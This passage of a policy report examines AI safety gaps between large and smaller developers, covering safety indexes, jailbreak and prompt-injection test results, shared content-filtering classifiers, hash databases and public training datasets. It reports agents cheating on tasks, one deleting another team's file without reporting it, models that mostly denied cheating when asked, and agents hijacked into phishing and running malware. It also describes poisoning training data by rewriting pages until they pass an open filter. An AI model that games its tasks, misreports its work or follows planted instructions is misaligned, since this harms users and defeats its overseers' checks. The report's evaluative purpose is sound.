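| Alibaba Cloud | C- | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

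The current harms domain comes closest to measuring how models behave, while the other three depend mostly on what a company publishes and how its managers run it. Meta received a better grade than Z.ai for its safety framework, the document explaining how a company will assess and limit its models' risks, but a worse grade for current harms. The reviewers urged Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full framework. xAI has published one but still failed on current harms.

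Blankvoort and colleagues looked for the training-data summaries that the EU requires and found that large companies were not ahead of smaller ones even in this paperwork.

### Resistance to harmful requests

The widest gap between American and Chinese models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body and part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its refusal training, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

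CAISI also tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, by giving them malicious instructions to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The evaluation had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". This is a good reason to examine which models and tests CAISI chose, but the political purpose can hardly explain a gap between 94 and 8.

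A more recent Chinese model did about as badly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attacks. None of those attacks worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic published the work and sells Claude, so it has an interest in the comparison.

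Gray Swan, a security start-up, measures the same kind of weakness across more developers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 54 models and estimates the chance that one jailbreak attempt will extract help with chemical or biological weapons. The estimates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, they are 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. Both companies are incumbents that keep their weights private, yet an attempt is about four times as likely to extract help with chemical weapons from Google's model.

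A low attack success rate also offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once about 77 per cent of the time at a success rate of 2.9 per cent per attempt, and about 96 per cent of the time at 6.2 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a request that fails ten times may be one the model will never answer. Persistence still narrows the difference between a good safeguard and a fairly good one.

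In November 2026, Gray Swan also ran a public contest in which 4,508 people tried to break models. Attempts succeeded most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4 per cent, and least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3 per cent. Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world, so it could have afforded stronger safeguards.

### Cheating and hijacked agents

Gray Swan's test of cheating shows the widest differences of all, mostly between wealthy companies. In this test, an agent cheats when it satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant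 five times.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
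| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each score is an estimate with a large margin of error. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly lie between 1.2 and 7.8 per cent, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but a margin of that size could not explain the difference between a score of 50 and a score of 5.

Cheating rates among Google's models alone range over 55 percentage points, twice the spread among the four open-weight models. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, from the same company. A developer's size cannot explain differences between its own models, and a buyer who chose Google for its reputation could get either a fairly honest agent or the worst in the table.

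The open-weight group scores worse on cheating than OpenAI and Anthropic. It includes models from Z.ai and Moonshot AI, but also one from Nvidia, a large company, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Leading models also cheat when the test is harder or different. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five of them on cyber tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

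Rankings also change with the type of failure. In Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Google's newest models were among the most resistant. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. It is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, although its results so far have been unfavourable to the company.

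### Which of these failures filtering could prevent

Models mostly learn to cheat after pretraining, during reinforcement learning. Developers reward a model for reaching the desired result, and it can find ways to earn the reward without doing the work. Removing weapons instructions from the pretraining data would not affect this. Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. Text about AI could have some influence on misbehaviour, since Tice and colleagues changed how often models chose to misbehave by adding stories of well-behaved AI.

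Jailbreak tests are less relevant to filtering than they look, because they measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, not what information it contains. Suppose one developer filters hazardous biology out of its training data and another does not, and both models refuse every harmful request. The models would get the same score, but a malicious user who removed the refusals by fine-tuning would learn much more from the unfiltered one. A filtered model that answered a harmful request badly might even score worse than an unfiltered one that refused it.

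Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index with the same limit. It can show which models have good refusal training, but not which developers filtered their data. The index combines five evaluations into one score, based on how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Refusals carry more weight, but a model that refuses everything can't come top because harmless requests also count. The index covers harms such as self-harm, child abuse and weapons, and leaves out bias and privacy for now.

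Testers would have to measure hazardous knowledge with the safeguards removed to detect the effect of filtering, as the *Deep Ignorance* team did with its own models. That knowledge matters most in open-weight models, and the best of them do well on hard science questions. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, the model scored 90 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent. The questions are not about weapons, but a model that scores this well is capable enough for a missing filter to matter.

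Two models from Z.ai show that a model can become much more hazardous without any change in pretraining. The company says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from post-training, according to 钛媒体's *实测GLM-5.3*, an article on a Chinese technology site. Japan's AI Safety Institute then found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A filter on the pretraining data would have been the same for both models, so it could not have caused or prevented the difference. A duty that also covered post-training data might have affected it, but only if the gains came from data rather than rewards.

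### Other explanations for the gap

Differences in ability complicate the comparison more than anything else, partly because they can make a smaller developer's model either safer or less safe. The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measures whether a model can build a working attack from a given software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. On this measure, the smaller developer's model is less dangerous.

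What an attacker can achieve with a model depends on both the model's ability and its safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weak model can complete 30 per cent of attacks and its safeguards always fail, while a strong model can complete 75 per cent and its safeguards fail 10 per cent of the time. The attacker would succeed 30 per cent of the time with the weak model and 7.5 per cent with the strong one. If the strong model's safeguards failed half the time, the attacker would succeed with it 37.5 per cent of the time, making it the more dangerous model. Ranking the models only by refusals or only by ability could therefore put them in the wrong order.

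CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 Pro offers a way to compare the safety of models of similar ability, although CAISI has not used it for that. It placed 35 models on one scale of ability, on which a gain of 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. That gap multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, and the margins of error overlap. GPT-5.5, at 1,260, has more than twelve times DeepSeek's odds. CAISI compared the prices of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini because their scores were so close. Running the jailbreak and hijacking tests on the same pair would show whether a smaller developer's model is less safe than an incumbent's model of similar ability.

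The closest published comparison is by Artificial Analysis, which plots its safety index against its measure of general intelligence, so readers can compare models of similar ability. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers. This fairly reflects what a determined attacker could do with each, but it means that a closed model's score may include the effect of screening software, while an open model's score reflects only the safeguards inside the model. Since newcomers often publish their weights, part of any difference between large and small developers on this index comes from the difference between closed and open release.

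Open weights alone do not explain weak resistance to jailbreaks. The American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. If the 8 per cent figure covers that model, an open-weight model can resist a common jailbreak far better than DeepSeek's did. The harm from a weak safeguard also depends on how many people use the model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, found that a month after release, Moonshot AI's model had less than 5 per cent as many downloads as gpt-oss had at the same stage. A flaw in a large company's popular model could do more damage than a worse flaw in a model that few people use.

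The effects of a developer's size and country are hard to separate, because many of the smaller developers in these tests are Chinese. CAISI counts political bias as a failing, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the government's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. A Chinese developer that scores badly here may be complying with its own country's content rules, so the result is weak evidence of careless data work. On the Future of Life Institute's index, one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed.

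Commercial priorities probably explain some of the remaining safety gap. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is far better funded than most entrants, and concluded that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI. The four highest-ranked companies have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. A company that does not consider a risk serious would spend little on it whatever its budget, even if compliance costs fell.

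### Before and after the rules in Europe and China

The Future of Life Institute has published its index four times since November 2024, but the editions do not give a reliable before-and-after comparison for the EU's duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. The first edition covered six companies and the latest nine, and the European Commission could not enforce the duties until two months after the latest edition's evidence ended. The EU's law also covers any company that sells in Europe, so almost every company in the index faces the same duties and none can serve as an unaffected comparison.

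One pattern in the latest edition fits the worry that safety rules favour large firms. As American and European compliance deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks, while Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral still lacked full ones. Rules may therefore be widening the gap in documentation. But these frameworks concern the risks of the most advanced models, not training data, and xAI received a failing grade despite having one. Mistral came last, so being based in the strictly regulated EU did not make up for its other weaknesses.

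China comes closer to requiring developers to filter training data, and its developers publish many open-weight models. But CAISI's tests do not track the safeguards of Chinese models over time either. CAISI tested DeepSeek's safeguards in 2025, but its published evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro measure ability and other matters, such as censorship or price. These tests therefore cannot show whether Chinese models became harder to misuse after China introduced its national standard for training data.

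### What would show that a rule had widened the gap

A convincing study would compare incumbents' and entrants' models of similar ability, from before and after the rule, and test them for hazardous knowledge with their safeguards removed. It would also need to test for a harm the rule did not cover, to estimate what would have happened without the rule. For example, if a government ordered developers to filter hazardous biology but not hazardous chemistry out of their training data, testers could measure the share of hazardous questions in both subjects that each group's models answered correctly.

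| Subject and group | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, incumbents | 40% | 25% |
| Biology, entrants | 45% | 43% |
| Chemistry, incumbents | 40% | 38% |
| Chemistry, entrants | 45% | 46% |

The gap in biology grows from 5 points to 18, and the gap in chemistry from 5 to 8, so the rule appears to have widened the safety gap by 10 points. It also seems to have made the entrants' models slightly safer, since their knowledge of hazardous biology fell by 2 points while their knowledge of hazardous chemistry rose by 1. The gap widened because the incumbents' models improved much more. To show that a rule made newcomers' models less safe, a study would have to find that those models' knowledge of hazardous biology had risen relative to their knowledge of hazardous chemistry.

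Even that design has weaknesses. A developer that builds a biology filter may well build a chemistry one at the same time, which would hide part of the rule's effect. Entrants that abandoned pretraining because of the rule would have no model to test. If they were more careful than the rest, the remaining entrants would look less safe as a group even though none had changed its practices.

Nobody appears to have all the data for such a study, but different organisations hold parts of it. Gray Swan has comparable misuse scores for 54 models and keeps its questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but the scores measure the models' safeguards, not their underlying knowledge. CAISI rates models' ability on a common scale. Only the developers know how they filtered their data, and they seldom publish the details. The EU's AI Office can now demand documents from developers and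 evaluate their models, so it could compare the documents with the results. However, the EU has no general duty to filter training data, so the Office could not measure the effect of one.

China offers the best chance of a retrospective study, because researchers can still download older open-weight models. They could remove the safeguards from DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and V4 Pro, released in 2026, and ask both models the same hazardous questions. They would also need older models from the incumbents. Many of those are available only through their developers' services, so researchers cannot remove the safeguards, and they cannot test a model at all once its developer has withdrawn it.

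## Shared filtering tools

Much of a small developer's filtering cost is for work that somebody could do once for everyone. In the earlier invented example, a filtering duty took 52 per cent of the smallest developer's $3 million training budget, mainly because the developer paid specialists $400,000 to define the harms and engineers $700,000 to build the classifiers. If a free classifier replaced this work and each developer spent $100,000 testing it on its own data, every developer would save $1 million, but the saving would make much difference only to the smaller ones.

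| Training budget | Cost with its own filter | Cost with a shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 52% | 19% |
| $41 million | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| $1 billion | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The smallest developer still pays a share about nine times as large as the largest developer's. It has to run the filter, pay people to check a sample of the results, document the work and get legal advice. It is also responsible for whatever the filter misses, since free software normally comes without a warranty.

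### Fingerprints of known images

The oldest shared tools find copies of images that analysts have already confirmed as child sexual abuse material. A program turns each image it checks into a string of numbers, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of confirmed images. The developer doesn't need to hold the confirmed images, which would be a crime in many countries.

Some hashes, such as MD5 and SHA256, match only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes the hash completely. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose staff assess reports of abuse material, describes both in *Separating fact from fiction* as everyday tools for verifying files. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Dartmouth College, shrinks a picture, converts it to greyscale and records how the brightness changes across it, so a resized or recompressed copy gets a similar fingerprint.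 Microsoft offers PhotoDNA free to organisations it approves, and Thorn, an American child-protection non-profit, sells software that combines matching with a classifier for new images. The lists need constant updating, and the foundation added 317,101 images and videos to its own in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

Matching rarely flags a harmless picture, but it cannot find an image that nobody has listed. Finding new images, including AI-generated ones, takes a classifier, and there is little public evidence on how often these classifiers err. A British research centre examined five prototypes for encrypted messaging services and, in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention and Detection*, described the work as the first independent, public evaluation of industry tools of this kind. Claudia Peersman of the University of Bristol and colleagues found that existing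 detection tools often do worse on victims from under-represented backgrounds, according to Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind*. In November 2026, ROOST, a non-profit that publishes free safety software, announced an independent study of these tools' accuracy, led by Rebecca Portnoff.

Developers of open image models have particular trouble getting filtering tools. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a November 2024 meeting of more than 45 specialists, who mostly discussed safeguards added after pretraining. They made an exception for abuse images in open datasets, because open developers repeatedly lacked the tools and expertise to remove them. This lack matters more now that the EU has banned systems that generate such images.

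### Classifiers that anyone can download

Fingerprints work poorly for text because people can word the same instructions in many ways, so text filters rely mostly on classifiers. Meta's Llama Guard sorts messages into a fixed list of harms, while more recent tools let the user write the rules. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that takes a written policy and a piece of text, then returns a verdict on whether the text breaks the policy, along with its reasoning. A developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the classifier.

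Mistral's Shieldstral is smaller and faster. It takes a document and a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and returns the probability that the answer is yes. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues trained it on about 54.1 million examples (*Shieldstral*, 2026). They used a language model to discard public examples whose labels looked wrong, and to rewrite harmless texts into near misses that would teach the classifier fine distinctions. An entrant that downloads Shieldstral avoids this work. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard both carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, though gpt-oss-safeguard also has a usage policy. Meta releases Llama Guard under its own licence, which sets more conditions.

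Calvi and colleagues compared Shieldstral with other open classifiers. The table shows each classifier's F1 score for detecting harmful prompts, the same measure Chen and colleagues used but scored out of 100. Researchers released WildGuard and PolyGuard with academic papers. The last column covers languages other than the ten listed separately.

| Classifier | Size (parameters) | English | Indonesian | Other languages |
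|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | 3 billion | 91.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 91.4 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| PolyGuard | 7 billion | 90.1 | 74.5 | 79.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (Nvidia) | 4 billion | 88.7 | 77.0 | 83.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 20 billion | 87.7 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 billion | 56.9 | 42.8 | 48.0 |

Mistral tested its own product here, and Shieldstral did poorly on prompts outside English. A start-up that chose Shieldstral for its English score and then filtered Indonesian prompts would get a much worse filter than it expected. Small size does not explain the weakness, since Nvidia's classifier is almost as small and does well in other languages. Shieldstral does much better on a chatbot's responses, scoring 88.4 in English and 88.5 in the other languages, so a single average can hide the weakness that matters to a particular developer.

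OpenAI's own tests were harder in that they gave each classifier several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the classifier was right on all of them. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger open model was correct 46.3 per cent of the time, the smaller one 43.6 per cent, and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's unreleased internal tool, 52.2 per cent. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat its open models, especially on complex risks, but entrants seldom have that many.

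### Chat messages and web pages

Most of these classifiers were built for conversations and trained on them. Calvi and colleagues' text tests consist mainly of prompts and chatbot replies, whereas pretraining data include scientific papers, forum archives and badly formatted web pages. Shieldstral scored 93.6 on text about weapons of mass destruction, but a language model wrote those test items by rewriting harmless texts, so a high score is weak evidence that a classifier could recognise a dangerous laboratory method halfway through a virology paper. Chen and colleagues found that a classifier can do well on synthetic documents and still fail on real web pages.

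Even a classifier that worked equally well on both kinds of text would score much lower on a web crawl, because harmful pages are rare there. For example, a classifier might catch 90 per cent of harmful pages and wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless ones. If half the pages in a test are harmful, about 95 per cent of the pages it flags are harmful and its F1 is 92. If one page in 1,000 is harmful, it flags 900 harmful pages and about 50,000 harmless ones in every million. About 98 per cent of the pages it flags are harmless, and its F1 falls below 4.

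A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability that a page is harmful before removing it, but it will then miss more harmful pages. To choose a sensible cut-off, it has to label a sample of its own data. The example at the start of this section therefore includes $100,000 for testing, which may be too little for a developer working in several languages.

Running a shared classifier can also take more computation than running a purpose-built one. Running a model on text takes about a third as many operations per parameter as pretraining it on the same text, so a 3-billion-parameter classifier that read every token of the training data would use about 14 per cent as much computation as training a model of 6.9 billion parameters, the size used in *Deep Ignorance*. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figure would be 1.4 per cent. Ponak explains in *Welcoming Mistral's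 Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that a user with several policies asks Shieldstral a separate question for each. Checking ten policies would therefore take about ten times as much computation.

Using a blocklist first reduces the computation needed. If it flagged 8.42 per cent of the text, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*, asking one question about the flagged text would take about 1.2 per cent of the smaller developer's training computation. When monitoring its own services, OpenAI similarly uses small, fast classifiers to decide what its slower reasoning model should read. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16 per cent of total computing in some of its recent launches. Making filtering tools more widely available does not remove the need for this computation, and ROOST (2026) acknowledges that running a good classifier on everything has historically been expensive, slow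 or both.

The tools suit fine-tuning data much better. These datasets are smaller and often consist of prompts and replies, which the classifiers handle best. According to Ponak, Mistral built Shieldstral partly to screen its own fine-tuning data, and the model fits on one consumer graphics chip. Ponak mentions screening tens of millions of samples, whereas *Deep Ignorance* began with about 410 million pretraining documents. Most entrants fine-tune other companies' models, so shared classifiers could help many of them check the data they add, but would not help with what the original model had already learned.

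### Material too dangerous to share

The companies and non-profits that share tools often keep the definitions and examples behind them private. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* points out that OpenAI released its classifier but not the policies and examples that guide its own safety systems. A newcomer must therefore still define dangerous biology precisely. In the invented example, if the smallest developer had to pay the full $400,000 for specialists, the shared filter would cost 32 per cent of its training budget instead of 19 per cent. ROOST is collecting well-written policies that others can reuse, which should help with common harms such as harassment.

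Weapons filters are harder to share, because the labelled documents that teach a filter to recognise bioweapons research would be close to the collection an attacker needs to fine-tune a filtered model. *Deep Ignorance* avoided this problem by using knowledge that scientists already discuss openly. A classifier reveals less than its examples do, but publishing a very good one could still help some attackers, who could run it over a web crawl and keep the pages it flags.

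François and colleagues note that tools for filtering out child abuse material are difficult to test because many countries prohibit possessing or sharing it. A small developer may therefore have to trust a list or classifier that it cannot check against real examples. One answer is to let a trusted organisation hold the material and give vetted companies limited access.

### The terrorist-content database

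The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that technology companies founded in 2017, has run a shared database of this kind for years. When a member platform finds a terrorist image or video, it adds a fingerprint of the file, from which nobody can rebuild the original. Other members compare uploads with these fingerprints and decide for themselves what to do about a match. At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million fingerprints of roughly 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

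GIFCT's membership has grown from four companies to 39. *Our Impact in 2025* (GIFCT, 2026) lists seven that joined that year, including Anthropic, TikTok and GitHub. X, a founding member, left the same year to concentrate on its own safety work. GIFCT names 23 services that use the database or are connecting to it. They include JustPaste.it, Yubo and Dailymotion as well as Facebook, YouTube and Microsoft, so smaller platforms gained access to fingerprints that much larger ones had collected.

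Joining takes work, however, because members have to publish regular transparency reports, handle users' appeals and commit publicly to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. Since 2025 GIFCT's staff have given applicants free help meeting these requirements, and three companies published their first transparency report that year. GIFCT's account of the database gives the number of fingerprints but not the number of matches each platform found, so outsiders cannot measure how much the small members benefited.

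They cannot measure its accuracy either. Members had left feedback on only about 2 per cent of the fingerprints by the end of 2025. Nearly all of it agreed with the original label, but members chose which items to comment on. The rest often could not be checked, because platforms delete the original content after a set period and it cannot be recovered from the fingerprint. GIFCT commissioned recommendations on accuracy and transparency, and promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to implement them during 2025.

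The legal scholar evelyn douek argued more broadly, in slides published by the US National Academies, that outsiders do not know what is in GIFCT's database, that people whose posts are wrongly removed have no remedy through it, and that the largest companies and governments hold most of the power. One label, for content that glorifies terrorism, had no clear definition and covered 72 per cent of the database. In GIFCT's latest figures, it covers about 76 per cent of the fingerprints that have a behaviour label. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* recommends independent oversight and public reporting on how operators handle errors. It also suggests preventing bulk downloads, which would make it harder for a developer to check a billion training images on its own computers.

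GIFCT's database would do little to filter a language model's training data, since it contains only about 200 distinct text items. It is useful as a precedent because competitors have shared a sensitive list for years and admitted small companies. But they have not yet given outsiders a way to find out how often the list is wrong.

### The same mistakes everywhere

If every developer used the same filter, the same mistakes would affect every model. Whether that is worse than using several filters depends on the kind of mistake. If five developers use separate filters that each independently miss one dangerous page in ten, the chance that a given dangerous page gets into the training data of at least one model is about 41 per cent. If all five use the same filter, the chance is 10 per cent. An attacker needs only one model trained on the material, so for open-weight models a single good filter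 would be safer than several equally good ones.

This advantage shrinks if attackers prepare for the shared filter. Anyone can download an open classifier and test documents against it before publishing them, so a person trying to poison training data could keep rewriting a page until it passed. With many private filters, the attacker would have to guess what would pass. Developers could restore some of the attacker's uncertainty by adding a private check after the shared one, though the smallest developers are the least likely to do so.

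Shared filters are plainly worse than separate ones when they remove harmless text by mistake. If one company's filter deletes much of the writing in a dialect, speakers of that dialect can use another company's model, unless every company has deleted the same pages. Tamar Mitts, a political scientist, makes a similar case about social media. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* reports her warning that centralising moderation gives a few organisations too much power over what people can say online. Tools that let each developer write its own policy reduce this risk but do not remove it. Ponak notes that a classifier may still follow the judgments it learned in training when the user's rules differ from them.

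### Dependence on the largest firms

Large companies supply much of this software. Meta makes Llama Guard, Microsoft developed PhotoDNA, and OpenAI and Nvidia offer open classifiers. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes how OpenAI helped engineers from other companies try its tools at a child-safety event that year. After the GDPR, websites dropped smaller vendors more readily than they dropped Google, and developers that need a filter could similarly choose the best-known suppliers.

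An open licence weakens the comparison with Google Analytics. A website that uses Google Analytics depends on a service that Google runs and sends visitors' data through Google's computers. A developer that downloads gpt-oss-safeguard runs it on its own machines and sends nothing to OpenAI, which cannot later raise the price or withdraw the copy. Switching to another classifier is also fairly easy when the developer's policy is a page of ordinary English that the new classifier can read. The developer would still have to test again, since Ponak found that Shieldstral works better with detailed policies than with short ones.

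Developers have alternatives to OpenAI's classifier. In Mistral's text tests, its own classifier, Shieldstral, matched the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's, with both averaging an F1 of 84.9. Mistral produced this useful tool even though it came last in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Two smaller companies, Zentropi and Musubi, have also released classifiers, as has Mila, a Canadian research institute.

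ROOST is meant to keep such software available whatever any one company does. It launched in February 2025 with more than $27 million from Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). ROOST (2025) introduced two free programs, Coop and Osprey, for organisations that cannot afford commercial systems or build their own. Coop helps staff review suspicious material, and companies can run its code themselves, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. Osprey applies rules automatically. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, stresses that each platform still makes its own policy decisions, unlike with a common list of forbidden content. The programs mainly suit companies that moderate what users post, so a developer cleaning pretraining data would need to adapt them.

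Large companies can still control a shared tool when a non-profit runs it. New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* objects that GIFCT's members fund it and that employees of its founding companies govern it. GIFCT has since added two elected board members for 2026, Discord and Twitch, but neither is a small company. ROOST's money also came largely from big technology companies, although its board now includes outsiders such as the journalist Maria Ressa. If those companies stopped funding ROOST, everyone could keep the existing software, but somebody else would have to pay for updates. Without updates, a classifier would gradually miss more as slang and methods changed. Incumbents also choose what to release, and OpenAI kept its most accurate classifier private. Entrants are still better off with the second-best tool than with none, but their filtering remains less accurate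 than the incumbents'.

Regulators could create the dependence that open licences prevent. douek lists the EU's law on terrorist content among the rules that make GIFCT "effectively mandatory". If a data-safety law named an approved filter, or if officials asked fewer questions of companies that used a well-known one, a start-up would have good reason to choose that filter even when another worked better on its data. Regulators could instead test filters on a confidential set of real web pages and accept any that passed, including one that a start-up had built or adapted itself.

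## Public training datasets

A shared classifier saves a developer from building a filter, but the developer still has to run it, check its mistakes and decide what to delete. An already filtered public dataset removes that work too. In the earlier invented example, a developer with a $3 million training budget spent 52 per cent of it on filtering with its own tools and 19 per cent with a shared classifier. If it could download suitable data and train on nothing else, it would pay only for documentation and legal advice, which would take 10 per cent of the budget.

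A developer that uses a public dataset accepts the publisher's filtering choices. A company that runs its own classifier can loosen the cut-off if it is losing too many chemistry papers, but a company that downloads the finished dataset may never learn that those papers existed. Everyone who trains on the same dataset shares its gaps. A company can also accidentally undo the filtering by mixing in unfiltered text.

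### The leading datasets

FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, is one of the most widely used public training datasets. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes 15 trillion tokens drawn from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web. To choose its methods for extracting text, removing duplicates and filtering, the team trained small models on different versions of the data and compared the results. It published the code and those models along with the data. It also released FineWeb-Edu, a selection of 1.3 trillion tokens from educational pages.

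The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, built Dolma to train its OLMo models. *Dolma* (2024) comes with a datasheet, a questionnaire about who made a dataset, who paid for it and what it is unsuitable for. Ai2 also released tools that show which text a model saw at each step of training, according to *OLMo* (2024). Ai2 has since replaced the data, and *Olmo 3* (2025) uses a new mix of 100 billion tokens for a late stage of training, with a large share of maths and code. Ai2 removed test questions from the mix because a model that had seen them would get misleadingly high scores.

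*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collects only text that is out of copyright or that its owner lets anyone use, change and share. People often repost other people's work under licences they have no right to grant, so the researchers checked the 1,000 largest web domains and chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels for video transcripts by hand. Common Corpus, led by the French company Pleias, has a similar aim but covers more languages. According to Kandpal and colleagues, it does not record a licence for every document.

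| Dataset | Size | Sources | What the filters look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 15 trillion tokens | Web pages | Quality, duplicates |
| Dolma | 3 trillion tokens | Web pages, papers, code, books | Quality, duplicates, toxic text, personal details |
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes | 30 sources, including papers, patents, court cases and code | Licence; in the filtered version, also quality, toxic text and personal details |
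| Common Corpus | 7.4 terabytes | Out-of-copyright and openly licensed text in many languages | Licence, toxic text, personal details |

At about four bytes per token, the Common Pile holds roughly 1.9 trillion tokens before filtering, about an eighth as many as FineWeb.

### No filter for dangerous science

None of the four publishers tried to remove text about weapons or hazardous biology. Their toxicity filters target insults, hatred and sexual content, and experiments suggest that this kind of filtering is less useful for safety.

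Filters for quality and licence may even favour hazardous material. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a classifier judges educational, which could include a clear lecture on virology. The Common Pile includes openly licensed articles from PubMed Central, the American government's archive of medical papers, because scientists often publish under open licences. A newcomer that trains on these datasets without further filtering gets well-documented data but not the kind of protection tested in *Deep Ignorance*.

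A publisher would not need much computing to add that protection. The *Deep Ignorance* filter took 2,880 chip-hours for about 550 billion tokens. At the same rate, filtering all of FineWeb would take about 79,000 chip-hours, or roughly $200,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. The publisher would also have to pay specialists and test the result, but it would pay only once, however many developers used the data.

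### Apertus: what a strict sourcing policy removed

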